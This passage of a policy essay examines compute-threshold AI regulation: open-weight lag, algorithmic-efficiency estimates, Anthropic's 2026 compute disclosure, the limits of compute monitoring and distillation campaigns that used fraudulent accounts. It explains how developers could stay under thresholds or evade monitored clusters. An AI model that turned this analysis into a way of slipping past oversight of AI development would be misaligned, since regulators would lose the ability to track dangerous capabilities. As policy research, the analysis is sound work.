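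How much this weakens the case for compute rules depends on whether the danger comes from relative or absolute capability, a distinction made by Sastry and colleagues. If relative capability matters, defenders with newer models than attackers may be able to limit the danger, and the newest models are the most important to monitor. But if any model above a fixed level of skill could help someone cause a catastrophe, however good other people's models are, the danger keeps spreading after the leading developers have moved on to better models. Cyberattacks are probably closer to the relative case, because defenders can use better models to find and fix flaws. Help with designing a pathogen looks closer to the absolute case.

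Compute thresholds can also miss capable narrow models. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, but its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of California's. It would also have fallen below the 10^23 threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biological models. That threshold lapsed with the order, and neither the EU's Act nor California's law has an equivalent. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models in any case.

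AlphaFold 2 shows that a model can have exceptional ability in one field of biology without a huge training run. It is a benign scientific tool and several years old, so it doesn't prove that dangerous models of this kind exist, but a compute rule would give no warning if one appeared. Sastry and colleagues accept this and say that compute governance is best suited to risks from a small number of very compute-intensive general models. They think governments will need other policies for specialised models, including military ones.

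Some supporters of thresholds expect even less of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk because risk also depends on who uses a model and for what. The paper concludes that compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It supports using compute thresholds to decide which models deserve a closer look, as the EU and the executive order mainly did, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

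### How many developers are near the frontier

A rule that covers ten developers needs only a small office to run it, not the large agency that thousands would require. Belfield expected that international governance could focus on five to ten companies, and the Commerce Department estimated that its reporting proposal would cover between zero and 15.

Cost is the main reason the number is small. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that renting enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost at least $100 million. Under the assumptions they list, the cost would be roughly $520 million. H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second would need about 94 million chip-hours, at $5.60 an hour. Belfield projected that by 2030 the largest run might use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, and that companies would have to invest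 hundreds of billions of dollars to reach that scale.

Reaching a fixed threshold gets cheaper over time. The paper reports that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every two to two and a half years. At the slower rate, a run that costs $520 million would cost $130 million five years later. The number of companies able to reach 10^26 FLOP could therefore keep growing even if the number able to reach the largest scale in use stays the same or shrinks. Belfield's estimate of five to ten companies assumes that governments raise the threshold over time. The laws in California, New York and Illinois partly deal with this by applying their heavier duties only to companies with large revenues.

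Current rankings suggest a small leading group with several companies close behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open-weight. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap in time. For each leading open-weight model, it identifies the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over several years.

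| Measure | Open-weight models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| Same index and date (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the leading American model | 177 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Mozilla) | Average gap | About 4 months |
| Length of task that models can complete, from METR data (Mozilla) | Fitted trend | About 4.4 months |
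| Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has not shrunk steadily. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November 2026, and Amazon Ergo 175 days in December. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real lag longer.

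The followers' models can now do more work than they used to. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks and longer, semi-independent jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. The same lag in months can therefore matter more than it did two years ago, because a model half a year behind is now useful for serious work, including harmful work.

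Six developers appear within about seven months of the lead on at least one of these measures: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Z.ai and Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi). Belfield's range therefore still looks reasonable. But Z.ai and Moonshot AI are Chinese, and an American reporting duty would hardly apply to them unless they rented American servers. Also, far more people possess a capable model than can train one, because anyone with suitable hardware can run downloaded weights.

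The followers may also need much less compute than the leaders. Raschka's catalogue lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. At six operations per token for each parameter used, its pre-training would pass the EU's threshold at about 30 trillion tokens but California's only at about 300 trillion. Unless Amazon used an extraordinary amount of text or a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, Ergo probably falls below California's threshold, even though it scores as high as the best closed model of six months earlier.

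When compute is used for control, the number of chipmakers matters as well as the number of developers. Sastry and colleagues warn that export restrictions give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Drawing on earlier studies, Ansari estimates that meters built into chips to count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari thinks a few companies may not dominate chipmaking for much longer than that total of five and a half to eight years.

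### Acting during training

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for regulating the development of AI as well as its use. Once a model exists, people can copy, steal or publish its weights, and a single copy needs so little compute that officials would struggle to find everyone running one. Harm can also spread far beyond the place where someone first uses a model, for example if the model helps design a virus. They add that a model might cause harm inside the company that built it, before any customer has access. Belfield notes that officials often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. All this assumes that officials can find out about a large run while it is under way, which becomes harder if developers can split a run between data centres.

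The rapid progress of open-weight models strengthens this argument. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, regulators cannot recall them, so a check before release is the last one that can cover every user.

The argument is weaker for dangers that depend on what happens after training. Cohere points out that risk also depends on where a model is used and on its safety measures. A developer or user can also add tools or further training later. A run's FLOP total doesn't measure any of this. Existing laws depend less on the timing of training than some proposals do. California's law, for example, mostly requires documents when a model is released. Belfield suggests that developers might eventually need regulators' approval before starting large runs, which makes sense only if regulators can judge a model's dangers before it exists.

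### Compute-centred and adoption-centred views

Belfield's assumption is part of what might be called a compute-centred view, the view that more compute produces more capable models and that capability largely determines how AI affects the world. Few people hold this view without qualification, but it explains why a government would focus on monitoring the largest training runs.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on progress in capability. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up the search for new drugs but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster and more efficient. Two of the three authors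 had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

This view is consistent with the fact that compute improves models, but it makes the FLOP total less important, because two models with the same training compute can have very different effects if hospitals and banks adopt one and ignore the other. Officials who accept this view would want to know who is using AI, for what, and what goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that go beyond making models behave well and limiting who has them. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these defences. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading models, which is good evidence for this part of their argument.

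Kapoor and colleagues' account of what slows AI down fits hospitals better than criminals. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new model, but a hacker who downloads one can start using it that afternoon. For that kind of misuse, a new capability may matter almost at once, so early knowledge of what the leading models can do is valuable. Kapoor and colleagues would probably use that knowledge to strengthen defences, as would Sastry and colleagues. Sastry and colleagues expect many dangerous capabilities to become achievable on hardware that no government can monitor, and they urge society to prepare by using the most powerful, governable compute. The two groups agree on some of what to do, though they disagree about what drives AI's effects.

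### Whether the assumption is hidden

The main defenders of compute rules discuss this assumption about progress openly, although critics sometimes say the rules make it "quietly". Belfield states it on the first page of the introduction. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress, cheaper hardware, narrow models and evasion as limits on their own proposals, and conclude that technical progress will weaken many of those proposals over time. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls for more research on the trends that should decide when thresholds change.

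The charge is stronger against the claim that a particular compute rule is worthwhile whatever happens. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) comes close to making this claim about registration. It accepts that rules restricting how companies deploy models need careful cost-benefit analysis and regular adjustment. But it argues that requiring developers to register models above a compute or cost threshold has little downside and a large benefit, because the government could track the leading models much better. That benefit is uncertain, because a register based on compute includes the leading models only as long as they are above the threshold.

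Defenders reply that a law can openly rest on an assumption and be revised when the assumption fails. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from three academic and policy leaders, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends that governments be able to replace compute as the measure, as well as change the number. Even *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), whose proposal for pausing AI training worldwide depends heavily on compute, would let regulators revise thresholds quickly. It uses compute rather than capability tests as the main trigger because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought to look for.

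This is a good reply if the rules are actually revised. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing, at least once a year, both the thresholds and whether the rules achieve their purpose. California's annual review can only recommend changes. The EU's AI Act allows changes to its threshold but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

Changing a compute threshold can fix only some of its failures. Legislators can raise a threshold of 10^26 FLOP if too many harmless models pass it, or lower it if general models become dangerous with less compute. But a threshold low enough to cover a narrow biological model that is dangerous at 10^23 FLOP would also cover a great many ordinary models, so the law would need a separate test for biological models.

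To notice when an assumption has failed, legislators also need compute and capability figures for the same models, including models below the threshold. Without compute totals from developers, an American state legislature checking its own threshold would have to rely largely on outside estimates such as Epoch AI's.

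## How better algorithms change what a fixed threshold catches

A compute threshold stays at the same number of operations until a legislature changes it. Meanwhile, better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods keep raising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image-recognition program to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which make no difference to a threshold counted in operations. But better algorithms also halved the number of operations needed for that accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

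### Effective compute

Researchers express these gains as effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Efficiency here is relative to the methods of some base year. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP with methods 20 times as efficient as those of 2024, the run has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP in 2024 terms, which is how much a developer with 2024 methods would have needed to match it. California's law counts only the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used, which is half its threshold.

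If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ today will take this much after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and better algorithms divide that requirement by g each year, the requirement falls below a threshold T after log(C₀/T) / log(g) years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates of g. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, California's threshold, would therefore fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 2.1 years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

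As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold also corresponds to a higher level of capability. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model trained two years from now with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP would be exempt from the law but as capable as one that takes nearly 10^28 FLOP to train today. To keep a threshold at the same capability for two years, legislators would have to divide it by 9 on the lowest estimate of yearly improvement and by 3,600 on the highest.

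*Training Compute Thresholds* adds that regulators may also have reasons to raise the threshold, such as the burden on smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. A single threshold can therefore be too high to catch a dangerous capability and at the same time too low to spare harmless developers.

Setting the threshold in effective compute would deal with the first problem. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes effective compute as a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. The efficiency figure depends on methods that developers keep secret, and it varies with the test used to measure capability.

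### How researchers estimate the rate

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. To separate the gains from better algorithms from those due to larger models and more data, they fitted a scaling law with extra terms for improving methods. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which most writers round to 3. Over the whole period, growth in compute still contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

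This method measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, so it misses anything a developer adds later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, compares models' pre-training loss with their capability, and its data suggest that the method can miss a lot. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

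Measured by loss alone, efficiency barely improved between GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI placed GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP, but not o3. If those estimates are right, a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover GPT-4.5 but miss o3, the stronger model. By contrast, 机器之心 reports that the evaluation group METR found OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in measured capability.

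In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how governments could halt advanced AI development, instead used test scores for models from 2023 to 2025, which include the benefits of later training. For each of a series of scores, Scher took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute against release date to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The median estimate across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

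The individual results range from about 2 a year at one score to about 30,000 at another. Scher's table shows that the 30,000 is based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that score reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25, so the 60 in the title depends heavily on it. Scher expected 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

A critic commenting on the post argued that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and again got a median of 16, with a weighted average of 44, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and because newer models get some of their performance from compute used while answering, which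 training compute doesn't include. But the critic also forecast that within a year some developer would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with 3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^24, a factor of almost 13, which is much closer to Scher's estimate of 20 than to the older estimate of 3.

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gave a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Ho acknowledges that the 2024 model wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate much faster or up to nine times slower. Every estimate also uses too little data, because companies rarely publish compute figures and tests become too easy within a few years.

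| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed, per year | Time for a capability to go from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction after pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10× | 1 year |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model to reach each test score, 2023–2025 | 16× | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Same | About 60× | 7 months |

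### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes catch-up, which is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute, from progress at the frontier, which is how much further better methods would take the leaders with the same compute. Catch-up is probably faster, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leaders' outputs. Catch-up is also the rate that matters for the decay formula, because a dangerous model trained with little compute falls below the threshold however its developer learned to make it. That is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously, even though they are noisier.

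The lower estimates have support too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources put the rate at a factor of 3 to 4 a year: Epoch AI, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a calculation from the falling prices of open models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates a factor of only 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability would take almost five years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25. But holding data fixed excludes one of the main ways developers improve their models, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the gains.

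The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the period's main innovations from small models and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Innovations described in other papers contributed less than another tenfold gain, which left most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained.

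They then trained models at several sizes and found that the benefit of some innovations grows with compute. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23, the total gain exceeds a factor of 20,000. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18, so that figure depends on the trend holding over another five powers of ten.

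Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with an invented example in which a new design saves only a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three quarters in a run of 10^25. If real innovations behave like this, a single value of g is too simple. The compute needed for a capability could fall quickly from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and then take much longer to reach 10^22, because each new method saves less in smaller runs. The existing thresholds would then quickly become outdated, but powerful models would stay out of reach of someone with a few chips for longer than the formula implies.

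### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP could miss highly capable models. He added that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on that threshold.

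Kaplan's article, published the same day, went further. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had come to account for most gains in capability. As AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it doesn't deliberately slow down. Ho and colleagues had found that compute contributed more than algorithms up to 2023, so the balance at Anthropic appears to have shifted.

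The disclosure helps explain why Epoch AI's list of models above 10^26 FLOP contained none from Anthropic. But it doesn't name the models below the threshold or give a compute total for any model, and a regulator would want that information. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with 9 × 10^24 both fit the description, but only the second would also fall below the EU's threshold.

The word "most" allows important exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26. Opus 5.5 shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October. California's threshold may therefore still catch Anthropic's strongest models and miss those just behind them, in which case the law would still cover the company.

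The counting method is only partly clear. backslashN, who started the thread, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning, which brings them closer to California's method than to the customary estimate. The statement doesn't specify whether they also include synthetic data generation, which the EU counts, or how Anthropic treats a model made by further training an earlier one, a practice Nesov thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI follow. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a first model and adds two further stages of 1.5 × 10^25 each, the last model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 if all the stages count, but 1.5 × 10^25 if only the last one does.

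Anthropic has some interest in the conclusion because it has recommended a 10^25 threshold since June. But according to IT之家, McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals and that the lower threshold would cover more of its models than of most other developers'. Publishing the information also puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Both points make the general claim more believable, but neither supplies the missing totals.

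### Who reaches new capabilities first

Pilz, Heim and Brown offered a reply to the problem of falling compute requirements three years before the disclosure, borrowing a distinction that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had applied to training data. Greater efficiency has an access effect, which is that more developers can reach a given performance because it takes less investment. It also has a performance effect, which is that the same investment achieves better performance.

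Pilz and colleagues write performance as a function of money spent on training compute. It combines the number of operations a dollar buys with the performance those operations produce. An improvement in either benefits every developer, including those already ahead. Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and both use the same algorithms, which become ten times more efficient each year. At first, only the leader can reach a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP. A year later the follower can reach it too, but the leader's 10^26 FLOP now does what 10^27 would have done the year before, so the leader can reach new capabilities.

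On this account, dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first at the companies that spend the most, and overseeing those companies gives society time to prepare before the capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions. Leaders tend to increase their spending faster than others and to keep their best algorithms secret, which widens their lead. That lead shrinks if performance reaches a point where more compute hardly helps, and it disappears at once if a leader publishes its model's weights. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

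McCandlish's disclosure is compatible with the claim about who gets there first. If the leader in the example cuts its second-year run to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, algorithms ten times as efficient still give the run an effective compute of 5 × 10^26, five times what the leader had a year earlier and five times what the follower has now. The leader still arrives first, but its model is now below California's threshold. The reply is therefore still a good argument for watching the largest spenders, but no longer for identifying them by the size of a single training run.

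Anthropic still uses an enormous amount of compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A register of chips or clusters would capture such a company however small its individual runs were. But if Kaplan's forecast came true and a company kept every run below 10^26 FLOP, it would have no duties under California's law, even if it led the field and earned tens of billions of dollars.

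The reply also depends on the biggest spenders having the best algorithms. If McCandlish is right that Anthropic is more efficient than its rivals, the largest run won't necessarily produce the best model, even among the leaders. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 used more compute than some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. The Claude models came later, so this isn't a fair comparison of the companies, but a regulator who ranked the models by compute would still put them in the wrong order.

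Faster algorithmic progress also leaves less time to prepare. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms can match a capability once the compute needed for it has fallen tenfold. That takes 2.1 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and seven months if it falls 60-fold. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the leader's head start, now roughly three to seven months over the best open-weight models, to share information about new dangers and build defences. Where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology, they want governments to act earlier and limit the spread of the capability.

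### How long monitoring can last

Barnett, also of MIRI, considers what happens when that time runs out. *The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later decided they had to. In the demanding regime it considers, states ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. This is the control use of compute, and it works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that can be trained below the threshold is safe.

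Better algorithms undermine both reporting and monitoring. If developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, governments have to lower the threshold to catch it. If developers can also train it on clusters smaller than the ones governments monitor, governments have to find and inspect those smaller clusters, which is more expensive and more intrusive. Barnett thinks this kind of governance would probably become infeasible at some point, for example when a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

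Barnett gives no date, but the decay formula allows a rough calculation. An Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second, can do about 10^22 FLOP in a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only that much after about eight years if the compute required falls by a factor of 3 each year, four years if it falls by a factor of 10, and two and a quarter years if it falls by a factor of 60. The true times could well be longer, because one chip has too little memory for a large model and some innovations save less compute in small runs. They could also be shorter if AI speeds up research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found it already does at Anthropic.

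These times are short for a monitoring system that takes years to build. Ansari estimated that computing meters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. Unless progress is near the slow end of the range, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would be trainable on one chip before then. A capability that would take 10^28 FLOP with present methods would reach that point two years later if algorithms improve tenfold a year, so monitoring that arrives too late for one danger could still be in time for another.

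backslashN concluded from the Anthropic disclosure that the day when unmonitored compute becomes dangerous was close and might already have come. Nesov's answer was that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then save a factor of three. Matching it would then still take 10^26, far more than a small hidden cluster could manage. The numbers are guesses, but the point is sound: McCandlish's statement concerns the most capable models of 2026, and nobody has shown how much compute a catastrophically dangerous one requires.

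Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government can tighten weak enforcement later, but it can't make researchers forget a better training method. To restrain AI for more than a few months, states would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well, and Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. This is far more intrusive than compute reporting, but a government that rejects it has to accept that its compute controls will eventually stop working.

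Because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, Barnett recommends acting early with measures that cost relatively little now, such as keeping track of chips and requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. This is a reasonable argument for cheap measures but a weaker one for expensive monitoring, since the same uncertainty means the monitoring system might be useful for only a year or two.

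Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may not suit governments with more modest aims, such as those that rely on legal liability or on companies' safety reports. An official who wants to know what the leading companies are doing can learn a lot without finding every small cluster. But a fixed threshold for reporting hardware also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient, a cluster a tenth the size of the 2023 executive order's reporting threshold can train a model as capable as a cluster at the threshold could before, in the same time. Under a similar rule, its owner would have nothing to report.

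## How distillation and model reuse pass capability to cheaper models

Besides using better algorithms, a developer may be able to train a capable model with little compute by learning from an existing model. The main technique is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Some also distill competitors' models, a practice American security agencies publicly warned about in September 2026.

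### From teacher to student

In ordinary pre-training, a language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training then corrects the model towards the token that actually came next. In distillation, the developer also runs the teacher on the text and records the teacher's probabilities. The student makes its own predictions, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce this quantity, averaged over all the tokens:

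loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but with p equal to 1 for the token that comes next in the text and 0 for all others.

Suppose a text reads "The nurse picked up the phone". Ordinary training teaches the model to expect "phone". In distillation, a teacher model might give "phone" 40 per cent, "chart" 25 per cent and "baby" 10 per cent, so the student model also learns how likely the other endings are. According to Epoch AI, a strong teacher can therefore give a student more capability per FLOP of the student's training than standard pre-training would.

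Someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers usually can't get the full set of probabilities, but they can still train a student model on the answers as ordinary text. Epoch AI classes this as training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model has written, though many people also call it distillation.

An early measured case is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the compute. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and including BERT's training brings the total to at least 103 per cent of BERT's compute, more than 34 times the amount used for DistilBERT's own training. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the 97 per cent is a poor guide to what distillation preserves today. Developers still use the technique,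 however. Meta trained the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models by distilling a larger one called Behemoth.

### A worked count

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, identifies three uses of compute in distillation: training the student, running the teacher to produce the training material, and training the teacher. Most policies count only the compute used to train the student.

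Suppose a teacher model has 1 trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses that text to train a student model with 50 billion parameters.

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) | 6 × 10^23 |
| Generating the text | 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) | 4 × 10^24 |
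| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Total | | About 1.25 × 10^26 |

Training the student accounts for about one two-hundredth of the total compute. Generating the text it trains on takes almost seven times as much compute as the training itself. Someone who saw only the figure of 6 × 10^23 would think the student was a small project, well below any threshold for advanced models.

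However, the total counts the teacher's training again for every student. If developers distil ten such students, each with its own 2 trillion tokens, the students' totals add up to about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, although the teacher and all ten students together took only about 1.7 × 10^26. Dividing the teacher's training compute among the students would avoid the double counting, but each student's figure would then fall whenever somebody trained another. The total can also exaggerate what a student can do, because even a student with 100 million parameters would have the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP included in its total, however little it learned.

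The student's own compute understates its capability, but counting all the compute behind it often overstates it, and no one has a reliable formula for a figure in between. Epoch AI says researchers poorly understand how much each kind of compute contributes, let alone how the kinds interact. It argues that this makes the problem harder than ordinary algorithmic progress, which policymakers could handle by periodically updating the threshold.

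### Synthetic data and reused weights

According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so counting only pre-training was nearly accurate. It is less accurate for a model such as Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained partly on text from OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o. Generating that text took compute equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget, though Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

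Epoch AI's estimates exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a model it puts at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP had used as large a share of synthetic data as phi-4, the European method would put it at about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI's count of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP may therefore miss a few that European law covers.

Models also help train other models in ways that involve little text. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI used models to create practice environments, including the tools, the tasks and the rules for marking them. Developers also use models to filter and grade training data. A good set of tasks could greatly improve a student model but take little compute to write, so even a complete count of FLOP would be a poor measure of the tasks' value.

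A developer can also skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would take less than 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### What came to light in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaching its terms by using its Claude models to train their own (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against set criteria, which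 can provide the reward signal for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests.

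Seven months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had named, and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models affected. The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

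A rough estimate suggests that a compute threshold would capture little of this distillation. Anthropic gave no token counts, but if the average exchange ran to 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens. The agencies' own figure, "billions of tokens", is of a similar order. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on that text would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of the 10^23 FLOP threshold for even the EU's basic duties. A teacher with 1 trillion parameters would need about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate the text.

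The amounts are small because material like this usually supplements a model's own pre-training, and they are a poor guide to how much the student models gained. Moonshot AI and Z.ai make some of the best open-weight models, and distillation probably helped, but neither document separates its effect from that of the companies' own research.

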